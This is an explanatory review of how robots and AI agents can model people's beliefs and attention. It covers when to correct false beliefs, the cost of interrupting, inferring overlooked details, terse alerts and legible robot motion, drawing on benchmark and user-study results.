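A robot that pointed out every false belief would be tiresome. If dinner is salad, it hardly matters where the person thinks the onions are. Suppose looking for the onions takes 60 seconds and listening to the robot takes 5. After the walk to the counter, there is a 0.72 probability that the person both wants soup and has an outdated picture of the kitchen. Speaking up then saves 43 seconds of searching on average, far more than the 5 seconds it takes. If other evidence had reduced that probability to 0.05, speaking up would save only 3 seconds on average, and the robot should keep quiet.

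Kolb and colleagues built a robot that makes a rougher version of this judgement. It lists the objects whose location the person is wrong about, then asks a language model which of them matter for what the person is about to do. With one prompt, 77% of the objects it mentioned were relevant, but it mentioned only 41% of those it should have. Another prompt raised the second figure to 86% but lowered the first to 56%. The researchers preferred the first prompt, assuming that people would rather have too few suggestions than wrong ones.

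*MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule, under which the robot intervenes only when a person's false belief is stopping them from doing what they are trying to do. In one example, David thinks an apple is where he left it, but it is now in the refrigerator. The robot does nothing until David looks for the apple and can't find it, and then fetches it for him. The benchmark is set in simulated homes and also includes tasks in which the robot has to infer an unstated goal.

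It extends *MindPower* (2025), in which a system watches a complete video before deciding how to help. In some MindPower scenes, the camera doesn't show where the missing object went. The correct response in these scenes is to tell the returning person that the object has moved, which corrects the person's false belief even though the robot can't find the object.

Zhang and colleagues also built MindClaw, a system for the new benchmark. It records where each object is and where each person thinks it is. After each observation, a component called the Trigger decides whether to update this record, reason about the person's mental state, generate an action or do nothing. The system generates an action only after it has judged that the person needs help. The table below gives the June 2026 results, in percent.

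| System | Stepped in at the right time | Stayed silent when not needed | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindClaw | 35.7 | 99.9 | 14.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.6 | 99.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.1 | 94.3 | 0.0 |
| OneThinker | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

OneThinker, a model for reasoning about video, got a perfect score for staying silent because it never intervened. MindClaw stepped in at the right time about three times as often as the best general model, but still missed nearly two thirds of the cases in which one of the simulated people needed help. When the researchers removed its record of people's beliefs, it completed no tasks. MindClaw had an advantage over the other systems because the researchers derived its decision rules from practice runs on the same kind of task.

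A robot can reasonably wait to correct a false belief about an apple until it causes a problem, but waiting is dangerous when the belief is about a hot stove. If the person wrongly thinks the stove is off, the robot should warn them before they touch it. A rule based on the expected harm from the mistake would cover both cases.

An agent must also be able to record a false belief without immediately correcting it. Older language models often failed to do this. According to PsyPost's *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, models often corrected users who said they believed something false, when the task was only to confirm what the user believed. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% for true beliefs to 64.4% for false ones, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. A kitchen robot with this fault could not predict that the person will go to the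 counter.

### What language models can answer

Researchers distinguish between literal theory of mind, answering questions about another's beliefs correctly, and functional theory of mind, acting well in response to those beliefs. Juneja and colleagues credit the distinction to a 2025 paper by Matthew Riemer and colleagues. A robot with only literal theory of mind could report that a person wrongly thinks the onions are on the counter, but still let the person search without correcting the mistake. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the "knowing-doing gap".

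Literal theory of mind has improved a great deal. FANToM, a 2023 benchmark by Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues, consists of conversations in which someone leaves, misses a piece of information and later returns. Each conversation is followed by questions about what that person believes, who could answer a question about the missed information, and who has access to it. The strictest score counts a scenario only if the model answers every question about it correctly. When the benchmark was published, people scored 87.5 and the best model, GPT-4, scored 12.3.

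In 2026, Lukas Frei reran a sample of 174 of FANToM's 870 question sets. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored above 60. The models did much better when choosing between two statements of what someone believed than when listing everyone who knew something. In one conversation, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly counted a late arrival as knowing about a story told before he joined. In another, GPT-5.5 left out a participant who had heard the information but had not explicitly said so.

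The remaining gap to human performance is hard to measure precisely because Frei used a language model to grade the answers, while the human score comes from the original study, which used an older grading method. Some of the expected answers are also debatable. In one scenario, a speaker seems to mistake a newcomer, Nina, for Elena, who had heard him describe a family tradition. GPT-5.5 and the other models had to say whether he thinks Nina knows about the tradition. FANToM's expected answer is that he thinks she doesn't, but a model that answered that he thinks she does had good reason, given the mix-up.

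Smaller models are less reliable. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues gave a false-belief task to 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Only 34% were sensitive to what the character in the story could have known, and larger models were more sensitive. This matters for household robots, whose designers may prefer a small model that runs locally, as Kolb and colleagues did for privacy.

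Fei and Zhao tested whether an explicit record of mental states helps stronger models. They made 448 scenes as text, images or video, each with six possible next actions for one character, and asked eight models to pick the most likely one. The table gives the average F1 scores from July 2026, which measure accuracy from 0 to 100.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Answering directly | 63.3 |
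| Reasoning freely before answering | 74.6 |
| Writing down the physical and mental state first | 82.6 |
| Full method, which also simulates each action's consequences | 87.9 |
| Full method without the mental state | 75.8 |
| People | 98.5 |

Removing the mental state from the full method lowered its score by 12 points, which left it barely ahead of ordinary reasoning. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the best-scoring model, the full method scored 26 points higher than direct answers in scenes about relationships between people, and 14 points higher in scenes about objects and resources. Stronger models gained less from the method than weaker ones, but every model gained at least 21 points. The researchers wrote the scenes to suit their own framework, so the gains may be smaller in everyday situations. The models also only had to predict what a character would do, not help anyone.

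### What they can act on

EnactToM tests functional theory of mind with 300 tasks in a simulated house, most of them for three AI agents. Each agent can enter only some of the rooms, has some private information and can send a limited number of messages. In half the tasks, agents also have private objectives alongside the shared goal. A separate AI agent writes the tasks. EnactToM excludes any task that agents cannot complete even when they share all the private information, so that failures are less likely to come from trouble with navigation or handling objects.

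In one task, only agent 0 knew which cabinet a picture frame belonged on, but it could not enter the kitchen where the cabinet stood. Agent 0 spent the first 15 turns on other jobs without telling anyone the location. Meanwhile, agent 1 guessed the wrong cabinet and sent agent 2 to put the frame there. By the time agent 0 shared the right location, agent 2 had no messages left and the episode was nearly over.

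Juneja and colleagues ran every task three times with each of seven models, and at the end asked the agents what the others knew. On the benchmark's hard split in May 2026, no model completed any task on all three attempts. The models correctly answered an average of 45.0% of the questions about what the other agents knew.

Those two figures use different measures, because the 45.0% is an average over single attempts. On single attempts, the models completed about 5% of the hard tasks and answered 45% of the questions correctly. When all three attempts had to succeed, the figures were 0% and about 16%. The gap is still large, but not every model has one on the standard split. The next table shows single-attempt averages for four of the models, in percent.

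| Model, May 2026 | Standard: tasks completed | Standard: questions answered | Hard: tasks completed | Hard: questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |

On the standard split, both Gemini models did better at the physical tasks than at the belief questions. Success on a task depends only on the physical result, so an agent can put a bowl in the right place without being able to say what its teammates know about it. The belief questions also seem to have been easier on the hard split, where all four models answered more of them correctly, and this accounts for part of the gap on that split.

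The hard split is also difficult by design. The agent that wrote its tasks worked from examples, 90% of which were tasks that current models had failed, compared with 80% for the standard split. The results show that such tasks exist, but not how often they would come up in a home. In 112 of the 300 tasks, the formal goal requires an agent only to know a fact, not to know what another agent knows. The published percentages and error bars also fit 40 tasks per split better than the 150 that the paper describes. With 40 tasks, a model that scores zero could still have a true success rate of several percent.

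All the partners were also AI agents, so any member could cause a team to fail. The researchers examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to problems such as withholding information, sending messages to the wrong agent, or asking a partner to work in a room it could not enter. *ToMAS* (2026), another benchmark based on failures in teams of AI agents, cautions that some coordination failures come from communication rules, tools or system design instead. An agent that messages a teammate it can't reach may have misjudged that teammate or lost track of the rules.

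In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller gap between answering and acting, at least for one model. In their tasks, the model has to get certain characters to end up with specified beliefs by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. For example, to give someone a false belief about where a clock is, the model can let them see it, send them out and then move it. Some tasks involve nested beliefs, such as one character's belief about what another believes.

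In June 2026, GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the 600 tasks. It was the only one of six models to outperform the human participants, although people's performance varied less across settings. On the tasks that involved false beliefs, GPT-5 did about as well when acting as when answering questions about the same situations, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about eight times lower when it had to act.

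The characters in these tasks only watched and went where the model sent them. In EnactToM, the other agents were acting at the same time, so information that arrived late could be useless. That may explain much of the difference between the results, and working with people is closer to EnactToM in this respect. But people can also ask questions, and someone who finds the counter empty will probably ask the robot where the onions went.

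## Estimating what the person is paying attention to

People can only ask about things they have noticed. Someone who sees the empty counter can ask where the onions went, but if a pot is boiling over behind them, the robot has to work out that they have missed it and then decide whether telling them is worth the interruption.

Attention can mean what the person is looking at or working on now, such as the recipe they are reading. It can also mean which details they consider when planning. For example, someone may look straight at an open dishwasher door and still set off across the kitchen as if it were shut. A third meaning is how much time they can spare for messages. Somebody about to lift a hot pan might take in two words from the robot, but not a whole sentence. An agent can estimate one of these well and another badly. A camera may show that the person is reading the recipe, but not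 whether they have accounted for the open door in planning their route to the table.

### Gaze and activity

Where someone looks is the most obvious evidence of what they are paying attention to, and people are sensitive to it. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (Farrell, Ziman and Graziano, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which participants watched a spotlight move around a picture. The spotlight either followed a real person's recorded eye movements or visited the same locations in a random order. Participants could tell the two apart better than chance without feedback.

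*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) reports that in driving research, early models of attention started from theories of how attention shapes behaviour, while recent ones learn from gaze data and reaction times. But a person can look at an object while thinking about something else, and a kitchen robot will often see only the back of the person's head.

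A person's activity can help an agent estimate what they are paying attention to. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) describes a model that estimates what an office worker is focused on, such as writing, browsing documents, a meeting or casual conversation. Its evidence includes the worker's calendar, the time of day, approaching deadlines, sounds in the office, the program in use, and sequences of mouse and keyboard actions. The model is a Bayesian network, which specifies which variables influence which others and how strongly. A fuller version also links each moment to the next, so the worker's earlier activity counts as evidence too.

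A kitchen robot could make a similar estimate from less information. Suppose it starts with even odds that the person is focused or idle. The person then says nothing for a minute, which happens with probability 0.7 when they are focused and 0.3 when they are idle. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they are focused rises to 0.7.

### The cost of interrupting

Horvitz and colleagues treated an alert as a purchase. The person gets information sooner and pays for it with an interruption, whose price depends on what they are doing. Since the system is unsure what that is, it averages over the possibilities:

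expected cost of interrupting = Σ cost(focus) × P(focus | evidence)

Suppose an interruption carries a penalty of 10 when the person is focused and 1 when they are idle. With the probabilities above, the average penalty for interrupting now is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3. The robot could instead wait for a pause, which it expects in three minutes. The penalty for interrupting would then be only 1, but the delay would also harm the person.

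| Cost of delay | Interrupt now | Wait three minutes for a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per minute | 7.3 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| 3 per minute | 7.3 | 9 + 1 = 10 |

The robot should wait in the first case and speak in the second. Waiting and speaking are equally good when the penalty for delay is 2.1 a minute. The penalty is probably lower than that for running low on salt and higher for a pot boiling over.

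The comparison assumes that the pause will come and that the robot will recognise it. If the person is equally likely to be focused or idle in three minutes, and the robot speaks then regardless, the average penalty for interrupting is 5.5. Adding the penalty for delay, even at the lower rate, brings the total for waiting to 8.5, so the robot should speak at once.

The robot may also be unsure how urgent its message is. Horvitz and colleagues average over this uncertainty too, and call the result the message's expected criticality. Suppose the stove is hissing. The cause is probably minor, in which case ignoring it does 1 unit of harm a minute, but there is a one-in-ten chance that it is a gas leak, which does 30. The expected criticality is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 units a minute, which is enough to justify interrupting even though a gas leak is unlikely.

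An alert is worth less if the person would soon find out anyway. The net value of an alert is the delay it saves, multiplied by the expected criticality, minus the cost of interrupting. If the person is going to check the pot in a minute, an alert about a problem that costs 3 a minute saves 3, which is less than 7.3. If they won't look for five minutes, it saves 15. Combining messages can help too. Two pieces of news worth 5 each don't justify two interruptions at 7.3, but they do justify one interruption if the longer message costs only 8. (An assistant can use the same kind of calculation to decide whether to ask its user a question.)

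The researchers applied these ideas to email in a family of prototypes called Priorities. To estimate urgency, they trained a classifier on about 1,500 messages, using clues such as the sender, references to future dates and phrases like "as soon as possible". One researcher then scored 200 messages by hand, and those scores had a correlation of 0.9 with the classifier's. That is a good result for one person's inbox, but it tests only the estimate of urgency. The paper reports no comparable test of the estimates of focus, which were part of a more advanced prototype. The costs of interruption are also hard to determine because people differ in how much they mind being disturbed. A robot that uses a cost of 10 for somebody whose true cost is 3 will keep quiet too often.

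### Which details enter the plan

Even when someone has time to look around, they don't plan with everything they see. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, proposed that people first simplify a task and then plan within the simplified version, which they call a construal. The theory, value-guided construal, holds that people choose simplifications that are useful for what they are trying to do. The value of a construal C is

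value(C) = U(π_C) − |C|

Here π_C is the plan that would be best if the construal were accurate. U measures how well this plan works in the real world, which includes the details the construal leaves out. |C| is the number of details in the construal and represents the effort of keeping them in mind.

Suppose the person wants to carry a pan to the table. The open dishwasher door blocks the direct route, and a chair stands well out of the way. A plan that avoids the door earns 10, and a plan that ignores it earns 2 because the person trips. Each object the person considers takes effort, which subtracts 1. A construal with only the door in it is therefore worth 10 − 1 = 9. Adding the chair lowers this to 8, since the chair doesn't change the plan. Leaving out both gives 2. The person should notice the door and ignore the chair, although both are in plain view.

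To test the theory, Ho and colleagues had 161 people steer a dot through twelve mazes and then say how aware they had been of each obstacle. Participants reported more awareness of the obstacles that the theory predicted they would include. A further experiment used obstacles that mattered for choosing a route but lay far from the best path, so that people would not remember them just from passing close by. Participants saw two obstacles and said which one had been in the maze. The theory predicted their accuracy and confidence. It also improved the statistical predictions more than any of ten alternatives, including measures based on other planning methods and on visual cues.

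These experiments measured what people remembered or reported, which is indirect evidence of what they used when planning. The theory also specifies the best simplification but doesn't explain how a person finds it. Checking every possible simplification against the real task would take more effort than planning with every detail included, so people must use some shortcut, which can fail.

### Inferring what someone tends to overlook

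Experience gives people habits of attention. Banerjee and colleagues give the example of a driver from North Dakota, who has learned to look out for ice, and one from southern California, who may have learned to ignore it. They add such habits to the theory as a bias term. A person with bias λ adopts construal C with probability

P(C | λ) ∝ exp(value(C) + H_λ(C))

where H_λ(C) adds λ for each object of a given type in the construal. A negative λ makes people less likely to take such objects into account. The next table applies this to the kitchen, with no bias and then with a bias of −10 for open doors.

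| Details in the plan | Value | Probability with no bias | Probability with the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 0.001 | 0.70 |
| Chair only | 1 | below 0.001 | 0.26 |
| Door only | 9 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Door and chair | 8 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

An unbiased person almost always takes the door into account, and a biased one does so about one time in twenty.

Attention-aware inverse planning runs this model backwards, from a person's actions to their biases. The observer can't see which construal the person used, so it adds up the possibilities:

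P(actions | λ) = Σ P(actions | C) × P(C | λ)

The sum runs over all construals, and the estimate is the λ that makes the observed actions most probable. Suppose the person walks straight towards the open door, which they would do only if their plan didn't include it. The probability of this walk is about 0.95 with the bias and 0.001 without it. Even if only one person in a hundred has the bias, a single such walk raises the probability that this person has it to about 0.91. The robot then has good reason to warn them about doors in future, but less reason to mention chairs.

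Banerjee and colleagues illustrate the effect of different biases with a simulated car on a grid. The car earns 100 points for reaching its goal and loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone or 100 for hitting a parked car. On ice, it slips sideways with probability 0.4. A driver with unlimited attention avoids both ice patches on the road. A driver with a bias of −10 against noticing ice drives over the first patch but avoids the second, because taking the second into account is useful enough to outweigh the bias. At −100, the driver crosses both patches and risks sliding into the parked cars.

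The researchers created 1,000 simulated drivers with random biases about ice, cones and parked cars, and tried to infer those biases from 125 drives per driver. They inferred the biases about ice and cones well, but not the biases about parked cars, even though those could have the worst consequences. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that most drivers in the model pay attention to parked cars whatever their bias, and so behave alike. Similarly, in the kitchen example, if the penalty for tripping over the door were 100, even someone with a bias of −10 would take the door into account.

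A bias does no harm while it has no effect on behaviour, but it may affect behaviour later, in a situation where the stakes are balanced differently, and the agent could not have detected it from the earlier drives. Real people also overlook dangerous things more often than a theory of sensible simplification suggests. An agent should therefore not treat a lack of evidence for a dangerous blind spot as evidence that the person has none.

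The obvious alternative is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the driver sees everything and attributes odd behaviour to unusual preferences. To compare the two, Banerjee and colleagues took 100 drives by a simulated driver who tended to ignore ice. They fitted the standard model to these drives, with a possible reward for driving on ice between cones and adjustable settings for how random and short-sighted the driver was. It still could not reproduce the drives. The original driver used two ice patches about equally often, whereas the fitted one mostly used the first and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The researchers had looked for a scene in which the standard method would fail, so the result does not show that such scenes are common.

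The last test used ten scenes of merging, changing lanes or giving way from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded real-world traffic. A trained driving program played the driver, and the researchers restricted its attention by hiding all but one of the other vehicles. In one highway scene, it drove almost normally when it could see only the vehicle it had to pass, but crashed when it could see only a vehicle behind it. The researchers also gave 215 simulated drivers different biases about which vehicles to notice, based on how the vehicles were moving. They reliably estimated these biases from 80 short drives per driver, or about 12 minutes of driving.

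The traffic in these scenes was real, but the drivers were simulated and followed the theory that the method assumes, making this a best-case test. The researchers say that testing the method on human behaviour is an important next step. Each simulated driver also kept one construal for the whole drive. A person in a kitchen may notice the door only when halfway across the room, and a robot using this version of the method could not represent that change in attention.

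### Mistaking an oversight for a preference

Banerjee and colleagues assumed the observer already knows what the driver wants. A household robot usually has to infer goals and attention together, and if it ignores attention, it may misread what the person values. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, illustrate this with Alice, who is looking for coffee. She prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. She doesn't realise she can walk through the building, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she planned with full knowledge of the city will conclude that she prefers fast food.

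The researchers turned this into a maze with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Blue blocks stood in the way, and some had light blue notches through which a person could walk. A person who pays no attention to the difference in colour treats the whole block as a wall. The observer has to infer both the reward R and the simplified picture of the maze, T̃, that the person plans with:

P(R, T̃ | actions) ∝ P(actions | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

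In the hardest case, a simulated person preferred pink but ignored the notches. They reached pink in one of three mazes and settled for yellow in the other two, where pink seemed inaccessible. A model that inferred only rewards was confident that the person preferred yellow, while the model that also considered what the person had noticed inferred the true preference for pink. The two models performed about equally well when the simulated person understood the notches, so considering attention helped mainly when the person had overlooked something.

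One hundred people judged the same paths. In the hardest case, 70% got the preference right, compared with at least 98% in each of the other three cases. The instructions had told them that notches are hard to see and that some people might not be paying attention to them, so the experiment shows that people can use this explanation but doesn't test whether they would think of it unprompted. Similarly, the joint model's designers built in the assumption that notches were the one thing a person might miss. In a real kitchen, a robot would first have to work out which of hundreds of details could be missing from the person's plan.

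How much can go wrong if the observer ignores construals? Rane and colleagues give an upper limit on the difference in performance between an observer that models them and one that doesn't:

γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × D

R_max is the largest possible reward or penalty for one step, and D is the furthest the person's picture of what actions do can be from the truth. A higher discount factor γ gives later rewards more weight, and it raises the multiplier on R_max × D from 90 at γ = 0.9 to 9,900 at γ = 0.99. The limit is therefore not very reassuring for long tasks, where one overlooked detail can affect everything that follows.

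This misreading resembles the one caused by false beliefs, but the remedy may be different. Someone who has left the dishwasher door out of their plan can already see the door, so saying "door" may be enough to remind them.

### Saying only what the person can't supply

A one-word warning works because the listener completes it. The Rational Speech Act framework, a theory of communication from cognitive science, describes this as Bayesian inference. A listener who hears a message u works out which meaning p the speaker intended:

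L(p | u) ∝ S(u | p) × P(p)

S(u | p) is the probability that a speaker would choose the words u to express the meaning p, and P(p) is how likely the listener already considered that meaning. The speaker runs the same calculation in advance and weighs how well the listener would understand each message against the effort or time the message takes.

Suppose somebody is monitoring four drones and hears "battery low". If they have been briefed, they might be 85% sure that the message refers to drone 3. Without the briefing, they would give each drone a 25% chance, so the assistant should say "drone 3, battery low".

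The framework originally covered single messages in a world that stands still. Das, Duff and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Ahead with RSA*, extended it to a sequence of alerts in a changing one. Their planner predicts how much attention an alert will draw to each reading on the display, and then how the listener's beliefs will change:

new belief = attention × true value + (1 − attention) × old belief

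For example, if a person thinks there is a 0.6 probability that a battery is low, and an alert draws attention of 0.85 to that reading, that probability rises to 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.94. The planner compares sequences of messages over seven time steps and picks the one that would make the listener's beliefs about current problems most accurate in total. The drawback of a long message is that it delays the next one. A fully specified alert, for example, takes three steps.

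In one simulated scene, four problems arose in quick succession. A simpler version of the planner, which looked only one message ahead and treated all users alike, named the drone in both of its alerts and had time left only for a beep. The full planner said just "battery" and "altitude" for two problems the user largely expected, so it had time to specify a rotor failure. Over 800 simulated trials, the full planner beat every simpler version. Modelling the user's beliefs helped most when the user was well informed, because the planner could then shorten more of its alerts.

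Those simulated listeners always interpreted messages as the theory predicts. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) tested the planner on 114 people in a monitoring task called DroneWorld. Participants watched 24 changing numbers for four drones and clicked on any that became critical. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds and contained three or four problems. A briefing beforehand covered either 75% or 30% of the problems. Half the participants worked with the planner. The others had a baseline assistant that announced problems in full, in the order they arose, until it ran out of speaking time and could only beep.

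| Problems covered by the briefing | Detected with the planner | Detected with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Most (75%) | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| Few (30%) | 86.0% | 74.5% |
| All scenes together | 85.8% | 78.5% |

The planner's advantage came almost entirely from the scenes with poor briefings, and the difference in the well-briefed scenes was not statistically significant. The simulations showed the opposite pattern. Well-briefed people already did well with the baseline, so the planner had less room to help them. With poor briefings, the baseline often ran out of time before reaching the problems missing from the briefings. The baseline announced 38.3% of these problems, compared with 94.1% for the planner.

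Participants had little trouble with the shortened alerts. They clicked on a correct number first 92.7% of the time, whereas someone who relied only on the literal words would have done so 29.0% of the time. Participants took about 0.6 seconds longer to respond after a shortened alert ended than after a full one, because they had to work out what it meant. But the shortened alerts ended more than a second sooner, so people still responded about half a second earlier, measured from the start of the alert. They did not rate the task as more demanding or frustrating than participants with the baseline did.

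The planner was designed to give people accurate beliefs about the scene, but overall their beliefs afterwards were not significantly more accurate with it. One participant said of the problems that "each one was forgotten as the next came up". This matters little if the person only has to react in time, but it matters more if they have to hand over to a colleague or explain what happened, as people who oversee AI agents often do.

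The two assistants chose different problems, announced them at different times and used different wording, so the experiment can't isolate what caused the improvement. The baseline announced none of the problems from the last two time steps in which new ones arose, and its users caught only 47.3% of these, compared with 89.5% for the planner's users. An assistant that used full sentences but skipped whatever the briefing had covered might have achieved much of the same gain. Comparing the planner with such an assistant would show how much the short wording adds.

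The planner also had information that a deployed system would lack. Because the researchers wrote the briefings, the planner had an accurate estimate of what each participant knew. The experiment used the original planner unchanged, and that planner assumes that the scene's future is known in advance. A real assistant would have to infer what the user has noticed from gaze and activity. It would sometimes infer wrongly and say "battery low" to a user who didn't know which drone it meant.

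Outside DroneWorld, people may also be less willing to infer what an assistant leaves unsaid. Das, Demberg and Feit cite a 2024 study by Alexandra Mayn and colleagues, in which listeners read less into an ambiguous message when they thought it came from ChatGPT instead of a person. DroneWorld participants knew that the assistant had received the same briefing, so they had reason to expect it to leave out what they already knew.

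### Networks that model their own attention

The methods so far rely on designers to specify what attention is and how it affects behaviour. Other researchers ask whether an agent would understand others' attention better if it first had a model of its own attention. They draw on attention schema theory, developed by the neuroscientist Michael Graziano and colleagues, which proposes that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention. In the theory, this attention schema helps the brain control what it attends to, and may also help it understand what other people are attending to.

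Researchers have tested the idea in artificial neural networks, including transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Attention in a transformer is a set of numbers that determine how strongly each part of the input influences the processing of the others, and it only loosely resembles human attention. In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) used cooperative games, such as cleaning a maze together, to compare five ways of combining attention with a second network that could monitor or control it. The best results came from the design closest to the theory, in which the second network learned to predict attention and could switch parts of it off. The advantage was marginal, and the researchers called the results preliminary.

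Farrell and colleagues then tested directly whether networks with attention schemas could judge one another's attention. They recorded the attention of one network while it classified pictures, and scrambled half the recordings. A second network learned to tell the real recordings from the scrambled ones, a task where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| | Observer with a schema | Observer without a schema |
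|---|---|---|
| Observed network with a schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Observed network without a schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

A schema in the observer helped somewhat, mainly when the observed network had one too, but a schema in the observed network helped much more. Networks with schemas were no better at classifying pictures, which suggests that the benefit did not come simply from the networks being larger. One possible explanation is that a network trained to predict its own attention learns to make that attention more regular.

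More recent work has focused on using attention schemas to help a network control its own attention. In *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025) compress a transformer's attention into a limited set of recurring patterns, then use those patterns to adjust its attention. They report more accurate image classification, faster learning and better handling of noisy images, but they did not test cooperation. None of these experiments asked a network to judge what a person was attending to, so their relevance to a household robot is still speculative.

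Farrell and colleagues tested cooperation between two networks that took turns colouring in a picture. The networks earned a joint reward for covering new pixels without choosing the same ones in the same turn. Neither could see its partner's current choice, so each had to predict it. Pairs in which both networks had schemas earned 2.04 on average, mixed pairs 1.91 and pairs without schemas 1.76. In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema coloured more and more pixels as training went on, while its partner remained cautious. Having a schema seems to have made a network easier to predict, but not much better at predicting its partner.

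## Acting in ways the person can predict and understand

An agent can also deliberately make itself easier to predict by using its second-order model, which is its estimate of what the person believes about it. Suppose the person with the hot pan assumes the robot will stay at the sink. The robot could save 10 seconds by fetching a colander now, but a collision would take 120 seconds to mop up. The probability of a collision is 0.2 if the person expects the robot to stay put and walks past without looking, but only 0.01 if they know it is about to move and look first.

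Moving without a word is therefore worth 10 − 0.2 × 120 = −14 seconds on average. Saying "behind you" takes 2 seconds and makes the same trip worth 10 − 2 − 0.01 × 120 = 6.8. The robot has to estimate what the person expects, predict how each action or message would change that, and score its options by what the person is then likely to do. (People can do the same for a robot by choosing actions that show what they want.)

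### Predictable and legible motion

A person can sometimes infer what they need to know from a robot's movement alone. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares the distinction to handwriting. People write their diaries in their usual scrawl, as their friends would expect, but write more carefully when someone else has to read it.

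To turn these definitions into formulas, the robot needs a cost function C that measures how inefficient a path ξ looks to the observer. The simplest choice is the path's length. The most predictable path is then the cheapest one that reaches the goal:

predictability(ξ) = exp(−C(ξ))

For legibility, the robot assumes that the observer is doing inverse planning. Once the robot's hand has moved from its start S to a point Q, the observer's probability for each goal G is

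P(G | path so far) ∝ exp(−C(path so far) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)) × P(G)

V_G(Q) is the cost of the cheapest route from Q to G. The fraction compares the path so far, completed as cheaply as possible, with the cheapest path from the start. A goal becomes unlikely if the movement so far would be a detour on the way to it. Legibility is the probability of the true goal G*, averaged over the movement:

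legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is larger near the beginning, when knowing the goal helps the observer most. Researchers still use both properties. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) measures predictability slightly differently, as the average log-probability of each step given the goal.

The two properties can conflict when possible targets are close together. Suppose two cups stand 40 centimetres in front of the robot's hand, one 10 centimetres to the left and the other 10 to the right. The robot is reaching for the right-hand cup, and every 10 centimetres of movement has a cost of 1. A direct reach has a cost of 4.12. The robot could instead swing out through a point 20 centimetres forward and 15 to the right, then back in to the cup. Treated as two straight lines, this curve has a cost of 4.56. The table shows the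 probability an observer assigns to the right-hand cup being the target, starting from even odds.

| Distance forward | Direct reach | Exaggerated curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| 20 cm | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| 30 cm | 0.73 | 0.81 |

At 20 centimetres, both paths are equally far from the right-hand cup. The curve is more informative because it is farther from the left-hand one. If the three rows have weights of 3, 2 and 1, legibility is 0.59 for the direct reach and 0.69 for the curve. But the curve is only 0.65 (e^(−0.44)) times as predictable as the direct reach, and someone who already knew which cup the robot was reaching for might wonder why it was swinging out. If the cups were far apart, the direct reach would soon rule out the wrong one, and there would be little reason to exaggerate.

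### How people respond to exaggerated motion

The legibility formula on its own can favour very large detours. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limited how inefficient the path could be, and tested seven limits online with 297 people. Participants watched a dot move and stopped the video when they thought they knew where it was going. Legibility rose as the limit was loosened, up to the fourth level, and then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a movement. They were less confident about the goal at the loosest limit than at the fourth, and more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither target.

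Finding the right cost function is harder, because a robot that takes the shortest path is predictable only to people who expect it to take that path. In another of their experiments, with a two-armed robot called HERB, the supposedly predictable reach did not match viewers' expectations any better than the legible one. The researchers then asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object, and got five different answers. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would have to avoid the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time.

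*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which 18 people each worked beside a real robot. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and gather the matching tea ingredients. When the cups were close together, participants identified the right one 33% sooner from legible reaches than from predictable ones. The total time per order did not differ significantly, partly because some people who had guessed correctly looked back at the robot to check. When the cups were farther apart, legible reaches had no advantage. All the movements lasted equally long, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a longer path takes more time.

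Participants also tended to rate the legible reach as more predictable, and some called it natural or direct. In an online follow-up, 16 people watched videos without having to work out the robot's goal. About 70% of the time, they chose the direct reach as closer to what they expected. People who need to know a robot's goal seem to decide afterwards that they expected the movement that helped them, so asking them is a poor way to measure predictability.

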